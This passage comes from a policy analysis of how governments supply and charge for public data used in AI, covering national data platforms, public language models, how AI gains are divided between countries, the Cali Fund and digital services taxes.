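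The National Archives is taking part in both the legal pilot and the exchange. It could reasonably give away legal texts and sell scans of old photographs, but without a published rule, companies can't predict which documents it will charge for.

Tennison (2025), in *What is a fair exchange for access to public data?*, warns that charging for access could shut out start-ups and make people think the government was selling their data. She also considers returns other than money, such as a company giving back the data it has cleaned or providing computing power to universities. Returning corrected addresses to a council would cost a company little and help every later user. However, developers have a reason to keep their best cleaning work secret, and an open licence gives the council no right to demand it.

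### What Britain can measure

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many datasets the library had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long they typically waited. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), gave neither figure. It said the team had added over 80 collection pages and that the portal listed over 46,000 other datasets. Users can get most of the data instantly. In a few cases they need a licence from the publisher, and the government does not track discussions between users and publishers.

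The government therefore knows what data it lists, but the reply does not show how many companies use the data, what they pay or what they make with it. Some of these gaps are unavoidable with open data, because requiring registration would deter people and would not reveal who used a copy later. The missing licence figures would be easier to collect, since each publisher could report its applications, refusals, prices and waiting times once a year. The National Archives has already released some of these numbers for its case-law licences.

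To measure the benefit of preparing data for AI, the library could pick half of a group of similar datasets at random, prepare those first, and test how well chatbots answer questions about all of them before and after. If accuracy rose from 60% to 75% for the prepared datasets and from 60% to 65% for the rest, preparation would account for about 10 percentage points of the gain. *The National Data Library roadmap* doesn't include such a test, and it lists finding out which data people want only as a long-term aim.

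### The EU's data labs

The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) focuses more on data that its holders do not publish. It plans data labs, which help companies and public bodies clean, label and combine their data or remove personal details. The first labs belong to the EU's AI factories, hubs that give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. Taking part is voluntary, and holders decide who may use their data and how.

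The Commission gives the example of a company that wants to predict faults in electric cars. Carmakers have the sensor readings but don't want to hand them over. In federated learning, each carmaker trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changed parameters. The lab then combines the copies, usually by averaging them in proportion to the amount of data, so a carmaker with three million readings would count three times as much as one with a million.

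Data holders keep their bargaining power under this arrangement because no developer gets a copy of the data. But market leaders may withhold the most useful data, since they have little reason to help smaller rivals catch up. Public bodies such as hospitals and transport agencies have less to lose from competition, so they may supply more data than private companies do.

The EU spent €336 million between 2021 and 2024 on 14 data spaces, the data-sharing networks that the labs will draw on, and planned about €100 million more from 2026. One year into its plan for AI infrastructure, it had 19 AI factories and 13 smaller branches, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. These figures measure capacity, not how much companies gained from it.

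Under the strategy, the Commission also aimed to make 30 million digitised cultural works available for AI training by the end of 2026, and to propose adding legal, judicial and administrative data to the list of high-value datasets by the same date. The proposed EU fee for very large companies exempts high-value datasets, so adding court judgments to the list would exempt one of the main kinds of document the fee could otherwise cover.

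European language projects had already collected 477 billion tokens, which would be only 1.3% to 3.4% of a recent large corpus. The European Commission calls the collection "comparable to leading AI training datasets", but that comparison is out of date. The collection could still matter a great deal for smaller languages, which have far less text on the web.

### India's AIKosh

India's government launched AIKosh, a platform for datasets and AI models, in March 2025. Contributors choose one of three access settings. Anyone can download open data. Everyone can see restricted data, but they need the contributor's approval to download it. Only people the contributor has chosen can use private data. The government told parliament that the platform's purpose is access to non-personal data "and not monetisation" (Rajya Sabha, 2025).

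The platform has grown quickly. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) reports 7,541 datasets in February 2026, and Sachdeva, in *Accessing AI Data*, gives these figures for use:

| | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 5,500 | 13,970 |
| Registered users | about 11,000 | 26,951 |
| Downloads since launch | 26,000 | 55,706 |
| Downloads per dataset | 4.7 | 4.0 |

An average of four downloads per dataset is low, although many of the datasets were new and a single download could be valuable if a developer trained a widely used model on the data. Sachdeva says that the Indian developers Sarvam AI and BharatGen have used data from the platform, but gives no source. She also points out that the ministry set no target and that there are no figures on whether the data helped anyone build anything.

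India spends far more on computing power than on data. AIKosh gets ₹2 billion (a little over $20 million), or 1.9% of the budget for the government's five-year AI programme, while computing gets 44%. Developers can rent high-end chips for ₹65 an hour, nearly a third of the global average price, according to PIB. This helps small companies that can download a dataset but could not otherwise afford the chips to train on it.

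The Indian government is also looking at ways to share more sensitive data. In July it was considering a pilot at IIT Hyderabad in which data trusts would hold industry-specific datasets under set rules, according to IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). In October it published a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

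### South Korea's licences and China's operators

South Korea has changed its standard licences for public works so that developers know whether they may train AI on those works. The four old licence types all required users to name the source, and some also banned commercial use or changes to the work. These conditions left it unclear whether AI training was legal. In early 2026 the government added a type with no conditions and an AI type. An agency can attach the AI type to a restrictive licence to permit training while keeping the restrictions on other uses. For example, a museum could let developers train on its pictures but still stop a company from printing them on mugs.

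This reform costs very little, but an agency can only license works it holds the rights to. It also produces no income, and foreign developers can use the works on the same terms as Korean developers. By contrast, only Korean nationals can apply to download the free datasets on AI Hub, a South Korean public platform that pays for material made specifically for training. This restriction gives local companies a head start, but it excludes foreign researchers who might have improved Korean-language AI.

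China relies more on sales. A local government authorises a company, often a state-owned one, to process official records and sell the results. A bank considering a loan to a small firm might pay to learn whether the firm has been paying its taxes. The company answers the question or supplies a score, and the original records stay inside a secure system.

National pricing rules issued in 2025 make this data free for public administration and public-interest uses. An operator may charge a fee for commercial uses, but officials cap the fee so that the operator's total income covers permitted costs and a reasonable profit. An operator with costs of 10 million yuan and a permitted profit of 5% could collect 10.5 million yuan, or 10,500 yuan from each of 1,000 customers.

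The EU's proposed fee for very large companies uses a similar formula, but China's operators are in a stronger position to collect fees because banks can't copy the tax records from another website and need fresh answers for each loan. But an operator's income is a poor measure of what the public gained. High income may mean that the data is useful, or that a monopoly is charging too much for it, and some of the customers may be public bodies.

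| Scheme | Data | Who may use it | Price | Return to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Data Library | Links to public bodies' datasets | Anyone, with a licence in a few cases | Mostly free | Better services, not yet measured |
| EU data labs | Public and private data that holders choose to share | Users the holders accept | Depends on the holder | Help for European companies, especially small ones |
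| India's AIKosh | Non-personal data from public and private contributors | Anyone for open data, otherwise with approval | The platform is not meant to make money | Indian models and products, not yet measured |
| South Korea's AI licences | Works owned by public bodies | Anyone | Free | More material for developers |
| China's authorised operators | Processed official records | Customers the operator accepts | Free for public-interest uses, capped fee for commercial ones | Fees and better services |

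### Switzerland's Apertus

Governments can also train language models themselves. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training corpus had 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The team published the parameters, the code and the methods for rebuilding the corpus, under a licence that allows commercial use.

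Most of the corpus was web text rather than Swiss public records. The developers left out websites that block AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from older crawls. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) tested the effect of such exclusions by training smaller models with and without these pages. The models trained without them had almost the same general knowledge, but did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing.

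Training the larger Apertus model took roughly six million hours of chip time. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $12 million to $18 million, not counting salaries, experiments or owning a supercomputer. Anthropic spent $18 million on computing and infrastructure about every four hours in the third quarter of 2026, though that spending also covers serving its customers.

On six standard tests of language understanding, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 69.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 at similar sizes. Meta and Alibaba had released those models in 2024, so Apertus roughly matched open-weight models about a year old. It was further behind the frontier models of its time, and frontier models have improved a great deal since. The tests also measure little of a model's ability at coding or long research tasks, where a weaker model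 is likely to fail more often.

Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offers Apertus to business customers, and anyone can download the model. People can run it privately, so its developers cannot count all its users or measure what they gain.

### GPT-NL's payments to data suppliers

The Dutch government awarded €13.5 million in 2023 for a Dutch-language model called GPT-NL. The research organisation TNO leads the work with SURF, which provides computing to universities, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. They set out to use only text that was free of restrictions or that they had permission to use.

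In 2025 Dutch news publishers and the news agency ANP agreed to supply articles in return for a share of the model's licence income. This avoids a large upfront payment and gives the publishers a stake in the model's success, but the amounts may be small. If 300 organisations each paid €10,000 a year and a quarter of that went to suppliers, the suppliers would share €750,000 a year. By comparison, News Corp gets over $50 million a year from OpenAI for its articles.

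GPT-NL has to compete with open-weight models that cost nothing to license and with commercial models that perform better. Its best customers are probably organisations that need to know where every training text came from, such as courts and police forces. If those customers are public bodies, much of what publishers earn from GPT-NL will come from taxpayers, who also paid for the model. That could be a reasonable way to support Dutch journalism, but it would not bring in new money from the AI industry.

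### Norway's test of protected material

Norway's National Library has digitised a large share of the country's books and newspapers, but much of the collection is still in copyright. Before deciding how to pay for the copyrighted material, the government had the library and university researchers measure how much it would improve a Norwegian language model.

In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), De la Rosa and colleagues trained some models on openly available text alone and others on the same text plus copyrighted books and newspapers, then compared them on Norwegian tasks such as answering questions and summarising articles. Adding books and newspapers generally helped, but adding fiction seemed to make the models worse, perhaps because the tests rewarded factual prose and a plain style more than storytelling.

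The protected Norwegian text made less difference when the researchers started from Mistral, an existing French model, instead of training from scratch, because Mistral had already been trained on a lot of other text. A country that adapts an existing model may therefore need to license less text, and would pay less for each text it does license.

The experiment gives a better basis for payment than counting words, but it can't be used to set a fair price for each author because it compared whole groups of texts. A novelist's books might also have helped a model write good dialogue even if they lowered its scores. Results from small models may not apply to much larger ones.

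### Whether a public model keeps value at home

Supporters of public models argue that paying foreign developers for every use of AI sends money and control abroad. A country that builds its own model also trains engineers to do so, and can check the training data for unwanted material. Hospitals and ministries can run the model on their own servers, so confidential documents never reach a foreign company.

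Much of the value of a public model can still leave the country. A foreign company can build a product on Apertus, the Swiss public model, without paying Switzerland anything, and the Swiss trained it on chips from NVIDIA, an American company. A hospital can run an existing open model such as Llama or Qwen on its own servers, so privacy alone is not a reason to train a new one. The strongest reasons are to serve languages that other developers neglect, to know exactly what the training data contains, and to be protected if foreign suppliers raise prices or stop releasing open models.

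If a public model is worse than a commercial one, the difference can easily cost the country more than it saves. Suppose a government gives 100,000 employees a public model instead of a $20 monthly subscription. It avoids $24 million a year in fees but has to pay for servers and support. If the commercial model would have saved each employee one more hour a month, worth $50, the government loses $60 million of working time a year. For routine summaries, the two models may be about equally good, and then the public model is the better choice.

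Some critics would rather governments spent the money on helping people use existing AI. Training staff and testing products can bring benefits within months, while a new model takes years to build and soon needs replacing. Such spending can also fail, as many companies in Bain's survey found, and a government would waste money if it bought subscriptions nobody needs.

Better open data is the safer investment for most countries. Accurate benefit rules and well-organised court judgments can improve the answers from any chatbot, including a public one, and are also useful to people who don't use AI. Foreign developers would share in the gain, but a country's own residents are most likely to ask about its laws and benefits. Open data also costs little, as India's budget for AIKosh shows.

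A government that still wants its own model could start by adapting an open-weight one with national text. Norway's results suggest this would capture much of the benefit. Training from scratch makes more sense for a country that already has a supercomputer and research groups, as Switzerland did. Before paying for a second version, the government could give a few hundred officials the public model and a similar group a commercial one, and compare how long each group takes and how many mistakes it makes.

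## How the gains are spread between countries

A country without a frontier developer can still gain from AI, because its residents benefit as users. The size of the gain depends mainly on how many of them use the models, how well these work in their languages, and whether foreign companies and governments keep the service available. People in poorer countries are a little over half as likely to use AI as people in richer ones. International schemes to share the income have transferred very little money. The Cali Fund, a UN fund that companies profiting from genetic data can pay into, had received $7,085 by October 2026.

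### A country's balance

The yearly gain to one country is a sum:

balance = users' surplus + profits at home + extra wages at home + tax collected at home + income from data − public cost of the data

Profits count after tax, and only if they go to the country's residents. Wages count only above what the same people would have earned in other jobs. Income from data means licence fees and similar payments from abroad. The last term is the public cost of producing the data. If the aim is to find out whether AI made a country better off, this term should include only the extra cost of preparing and supplying files, since courts, for example, would write judgments anyway.

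The sum leaves out payments to foreign developers because users' surplus is already measured after those payments. The tenant described earlier had a surplus of $60 after paying $20 for a subscription. If the developer is foreign, the $20 leaves the country, but subtracting it from the $60 would count the payment twice. If the developer is domestic, the country gains the same $60, plus whatever part of the $20 becomes profit, extra wages or tax.

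### Two countries with equal data

Suppose two countries, Hostland and Farland, each have 10 million adults and each spend $50 million a year supplying equally useful public data. All the developers are based in Hostland. Users in both countries pay $150 a year for a service they value at $400, so each user has a surplus of $250. Of each $150 payment, $24 becomes after-tax profit, $20 goes to extra wages and $6 goes to tax, all in Hostland. The other $100 pays for chips, electricity and ordinary wages.

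At first 30% of adults in Hostland use the service, but only 15% in Farland. Then Farland's share rises to 40%.

| $ million a year | Hostland at first | Farland at first | Hostland later | Farland later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' surplus | 750 | 375 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Profits after tax | 108 | 0 | 168 | 0 |
| Extra wages | 90 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Tax | 27 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Income from data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
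| Cost of data | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Balance | 925 | 325 | 1,050 | 950 |

Farland supplies half the data and at first gets 26% of the combined gain. If it adopts AI quickly, its share rises to nearly half, even though the amount it sends Hostland rises from $225 million to $600 million a year. It would gain as much as Hostland if 45% of its adults used the service.

If Farland could charge Hostland's developers $20 million a year for its data, its balance would rise by that amount. Persuading another 1% of Farland's adults to use the service would add $25 million.

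The example optimistically assumes that late adopters value AI as much as early ones. In the American survey described earlier, the average value users placed on chatbots was about eleven times the median. If Farland's new users each had a surplus of only $50, its balance would rise to $450 million instead of $950 million.

AI can also reduce incomes at home. If chatbots replaced 20,000 of Farland's call-centre workers, and their next jobs paid $5,000 a year less, Farland would lose $100 million a year in wages.

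### Where profits and taxes arise

The United States is the real country most like Hostland. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA are all American, though only NVIDIA made an operating profit in its latest quarter. A government can normally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a taxable presence in the country, such as an office. A developer can sell subscriptions in Kenya from California or Ireland without having a taxable presence in Kenya.

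Some of the income goes to other countries in the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Poorer countries have mostly supplied cheaper labour. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Kenya gains from those wages only if the workers would otherwise have earned less.

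A country can also earn profits by owning shares. Norway's public wealth fund has held a little over 1% of NVIDIA. In the latest quarter, 1% of NVIDIA's operating profit was $775 million before tax, or nearly $140 for each Norwegian. Most of that has reached the fund as a higher share price rather than as cash. Few low-income countries have the savings to do the same.

### Who uses AI

The United States hosts the leading developers but ranks only 21st in AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the first quarter of the year:

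| Place | Share using AI (%) |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1 |
| Singapore | 63.4 |
| Norway | 48.6 |
| France | 47.8 |
| United Kingdom | 42.2 |
| South Korea | 37.1 |
| United States | 31.3 |
| Global North | 27.5 |
| Global South | 15.4 |
| World | 17.8 |

The three averages imply that only about a fifth of working-age people live in the Global North. About 70% of the world's AI users therefore live in the Global South, even though people there are less likely to use AI.

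Much of the gap comes from internet access, which 90.1% of people have in the North and 65.7% in the South. Among internet users, about 31% in the North and 23% in the South use AI. Since the second half of 2025, AI use has grown by 2.8 percentage points in the North and 1.3 in the South. Microsoft stresses that the North's increase is more than twice as large, but the South started from a lower level, and the proportional growth was 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

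These are estimates, and Microsoft sells AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from anonymised data on the use of Microsoft's products and adjusts it for access to devices and mobile use. Coverage is thinner in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The measure also counts a person who asked one question the same as a programmer who uses AI all day, so it cannot show how much surplus each country's users receive.

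### Models in smaller languages

A model that works poorly in someone's language is less useful to that person. People in Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text, use AI less than income and internet access would predict, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. AI use in Laos has since been among the fastest-growing, rising 31% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026.

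The gap with English has closed for some larger languages. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50% of questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English. GPT-4o scored 80% in Japanese and 89% in English. On a harder version, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese (87%) than in English (85%). Microsoft thinks this helped to raise AI use in Japan, which grew by 34% in less than a year. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the models also improved in other ways, and Japan introduced new AI policies during the period. Models have far more text to learn from in Japanese than in Lao or Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi.

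A model's fluency in a country's language may matter less than its knowledge of that country's institutions. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, found that AI use was more likely to spread beyond well-paid occupations in countries where English is an official language. They attribute this to training data containing more of those countries' institutional knowledge, which lets models help with a wider range of jobs. If they are right, the case for preparing laws and procedures for use by AI is stronger. But countries where English is an official language also share legal traditions and business links with the United States and Britain, and the finding does not separate the effects of these ties from the effect of training data.

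### Two IMF estimates

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used an IMF model of the world economy to estimate how much AI would raise output over ten years. They first set a productivity gain for a benchmark country, then scaled it for each region *i*:

gain(*i*) = [preparedness(*i*) × exposure(*i*)] ÷ [preparedness(*b*) × exposure(*b*)] × access(*i*) × gain(*b*)

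Here *b* is the benchmark country. Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect a lot. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a region can get the technology freely.

In construction and local services, for example, the United States has an exposure of 0.67 and a preparedness of 0.77, while low-income countries have 0.47 and 0.35. Multiplying exposure by preparedness gives 0.52 for the United States and 0.16 for low-income countries, so the productivity gain in low-income countries is about a third of the American one. The model then calculates how investment, trade and prices respond.

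| Region | Share of world GDP (%) | GDP gain, high case (%) | GDP gain, low case (%) | Share of world gain, high case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 32 |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 19 |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 19 |
| China | 16.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 14 |
| Emerging markets, mainly Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 7.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 5 |
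| Emerging markets, mainly Asia | 8.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Low-income countries | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rest of the world | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3 |

The last column shows each region's gain multiplied by the size of its economy. Low-income countries get about 1% of the world's gain, mostly because their economies are small.

The model does not include foreign ownership, so it cannot show profits flowing from users in one country to shareholders in another. It is therefore not much use for judging the dispute about extraction, but it is useful for seeing where AI may raise production. Its productivity gains are also assumptions, which the researchers took from earlier work and scaled up or down.

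Fan and Nguyen measured actual use instead. They took samples of about a million conversations with Claude, matched each to a work task, and multiplied the estimated time saved by local wages. Modifying software, for instance, takes 3.5 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it. After scaling up for Claude's market share, they valued the time saved in 86 countries at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of those countries' combined GDP. Under other scaling assumptions, the estimate ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

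This figure is the value of the time saved before subscription fees, which have to be subtracted once to get users' surplus. The figure also depends heavily on wages. The 3.2 hours saved on the software task are worth $160 at $50 an hour and less than $10 at $3 an hour, even if the work is equally useful. A low total for a poor country therefore partly reflects low wages.

Fan and Nguyen also measured how far the gains go to better-paid occupations, on a scale where zero means no tilt towards either end of the pay range and values near 1 mean that nearly all the gains go to the best-paid occupations. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Fewer than 5% of Tanzanian workers are in professional occupations, so most of the country gains little directly. The tilt fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 32 of 108 in the previous three months. The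 conversations come from one company's consumer service, which does not operate in China and has attracted many programmers, so the true tilt may differ.

Two other institutions expect poorer countries to gain less. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, attributes the gap to industries that rely less on skilled labour and to weaker digital infrastructure. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, adds low education and limited access to finance. These studies rely on similar ideas about exposure and readiness, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent measurements would be.

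### Extraction or a cheap service

The sociologists Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias describe the taking of data for profit as data colonialism. Applied to public records, the argument is that Kenyan taxpayers fund courts that publish their judgments online for free, then a foreign company trains a model on them and sells the answers back for $20 a month. That is $240 a year, about a tenth of GDP per person in Kenya but about 0.3% in the United States. On this view, the profits, engineering jobs and tax go elsewhere, and Kenya becomes more dependent on a company it cannot regulate.

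The reply is that investors, most of them in richer countries, have paid for the training, and Kenya has paid none of it. Kenya still has its court judgments, and its residents can use free versions of chatbots or open-weight models. On this view, a country that doesn't host a developer has avoided a large financial risk and still gets most of the benefits it would have wanted from a successful one.

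In the example, Farland is better off with AI than without it, so "extraction" is misleading if it means the country has lost something. The critics' complaint about bargaining is stronger, because Farland supplies half the data but has no say in the price. Where few people use AI, as in much of sub-Saharan Africa, the benefit to users may be too small to make up for this.

A country would seldom gain by withholding its public data. Its residents would get worse answers from AI models about their own laws, while a developer with customers all over the world would lose little.

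### What happens if access stops

The case for relying on foreign models depends on those models remaining available. A company can withdraw from a country, raise its prices or obey its own government's order to stop selling there. Cerutti and colleagues modelled a milder scenario, in which export restrictions halve the productivity gains in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China. In that scenario, GDP in those countries is about one percentage point lower on average than with free access, and the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries.

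A country that adopts AI quickly has more to lose if its access ends. If Farland lost all access once 40% of its adults relied on AI, it would lose $1 billion of surplus a year, compared with $375 million at the earlier level of adoption. The loss might be larger for people who had stopped keeping up their old methods.

Farland could reduce the risk by keeping an open-weight model ready to run on its own computers, because nobody can take back parameters that Farland has already downloaded. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of losing foreign access for a year, and the local model would preserve 60% of the surplus, or $600 million. The backup would be worth 5% of that, or $30 million a year. That might pay for the servers and staff to run an existing model, but probably not for training new ones continually. Farland would also need to buy the chips before the restrictions began.

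### The Cali Fund

The Cali Fund is the closest existing attempt to get companies to share income from public data across borders. Countries agreed to create it at a UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, in 2024. It covers genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes, which scientists have put in free databases and companies use to develop medicines, cosmetics and seeds. The fund asks larger companies in sectors that use this data for 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue.

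The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Its first payment, announced that November, was $1,000 from the company TierraViva AI. The British government called the payment a "major milestone", according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. After $7 of interest and a $10 fee, the fund ended the year with $997, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *The Cali Fund Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026).

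Two more companies had paid by 20 October 2026, bringing the UN biodiversity fund's total to $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. Dwyer (2025) estimated in *Revealed* that the drug company AstraZeneca alone could pay £41 million to £66 million a year at the suggested rates, and the lower figure is more than 7,000 times that total.

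The main reason is that payment is voluntary. Negotiators considered words such as "shall", but the final agreement uses "should" for companies' contributions. A company that pays takes on a cost its competitors avoid and gets little in return, because it can download the sequences without paying. Dwyer obtained emails in which British officials invited AstraZeneca and its rival GSK to be early contributors. AstraZeneca replied that it was assessing its position, and GSK replied that it was waiting for more details.

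Companies also worry about paying twice if a national government does not accept the fund's certificate as proof of payment, and they want to know how the money will be spent. The drug industry's international association argues that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data. GSK told the British government that a charge on revenue would be disproportionate and suggested a subscription for users of the databases instead.

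Some of these objections would remain if payment were compulsory, but the money would not depend on goodwill. Consultants for the British government estimated that a compulsory 1% levy on the profits of large UK companies that depend on the data would raise nearly £64 million a year. They expected it to harm competition and innovation less than a flat fee or a subscription would.

At the next biodiversity conference, in Yerevan in October 2026, governments discussed whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on products that use genetic data, as the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* explains. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the suggested rates and supported temporary certificates for companies that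 pay. The draft would let the fund start spending before the 2028 conference only if the fund had raised $150 million. At the pace of its first 20 months, raising that much would take about 35,000 years. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that governments approved all the major texts, but it still describes the fund as nearly empty.

The draft's way of dividing the money could suit other kinds of public data. Half would go to the governments of developing countries and countries moving to a market economy, mostly according to a measure of their biodiversity, and half to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Nobody would have to trace a drug to a particular species. A similar fund for text could divide money by population or by the needs of smaller languages, without crediting individual documents.

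Its rates would work less well if applied to AI developers. Anthropic would owe about $68 million a year at 0.1% of revenue, based on its current sales. But a developer that made a loss would owe nothing at 1% of profits, so it would choose that rate if it could.

### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax takes a percentage of the revenue that large technology companies earn from users in a country, even if the companies have no office there. Britain has charged search engines, social media and online marketplaces 2% since 2020, and raised about £800 million from the tax in 2024–25. A government could tax chatbots in a similar way. If Farland charged 2% after its rapid adoption, it would collect $12 million a year from subscriptions worth $600 million.

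Farland would be $12 million better off if the developers absorbed the tax. If they raised their prices to cover it, users would lose about as much as the government collected. After Britain introduced its tax, Google added a 2% charge to advertisements shown there, and Amazon raised its fees for sellers.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to replace such taxes with a common rule. Countries where a multinational's customers live would have gained the right to tax 25% of its profit above 10% of revenue, if its revenue exceeded €20 billion. For NVIDIA's latest quarter, that share would be about $16.5 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI made losses, so they would have had no profit to reallocate. Negotiators published a treaty text in 2023 but missed their 2024 target for signing it, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider tax deal had no force in the United States.

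American retaliation makes it risky for a country to act alone. In 2020 the US government announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods over France's digital tax, though it suspended them before they took effect. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. That August he threatened to impose new tariffs on countries with digital taxes and restrict exports of American chips to them. A country that taxed AI companies could therefore lose access to some of the technology its users and developers need.

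Even a small retaliatory tariff can cost a country more than its tax raises. If Farland exported $2 billion of goods a year to Hostland, Hostland imposed a 10% tariff on them, and Farland's exporters absorbed half of it, they would lose $100 million, compared with the $12 million raised by the tax. A larger economy such as the EU can threaten tariffs of its own, so retaliating against it is less likely to be worthwhile.

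### Whether a state can charge foreign firms more

World Trade Organization rules on services generally forbid a government from treating foreign suppliers worse than its own in any sector it has promised to open. The rules exempt some measures to collect direct taxes, such as income tax, but a fee for public data is not a tax on income. A law that charged foreign developers double would therefore be hard to defend in an open sector. A private body such as the African research lab Lelapa AI has more freedom to charge foreign companies, because trade agreements bind governments.

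Charging companies by size is legally safer than charging them by nationality. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a Hungarian tax on telecoms revenue because its rates depended on revenue and not on nationality, even though the highest rates fell mainly on foreign-owned companies. The proposed EU data fee for very large companies is also based on size. But trade rules can still cover a neutral measure if it worsens conditions for foreign competitors in practice, and the US government used a similar argument against France. The EU could answer that the fee would also apply to a European company of the same size. A small country with no large technology companies could give the same answer, but less convincingly.

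A small country that wins a World Trade Organization dispute over an unlawful tariff may still have no effective remedy. The losing government can appeal and leave the case undecided, because the organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to it.

A value-added tax carries less risk, since a government can charge the same rate on foreign and domestic subscriptions. A 15% tax on Farland's $600 million of subscriptions would raise up to $90 million a year. Users would probably pay most of it through higher prices, so the tax would help the budget but do little for the country's overall balance.
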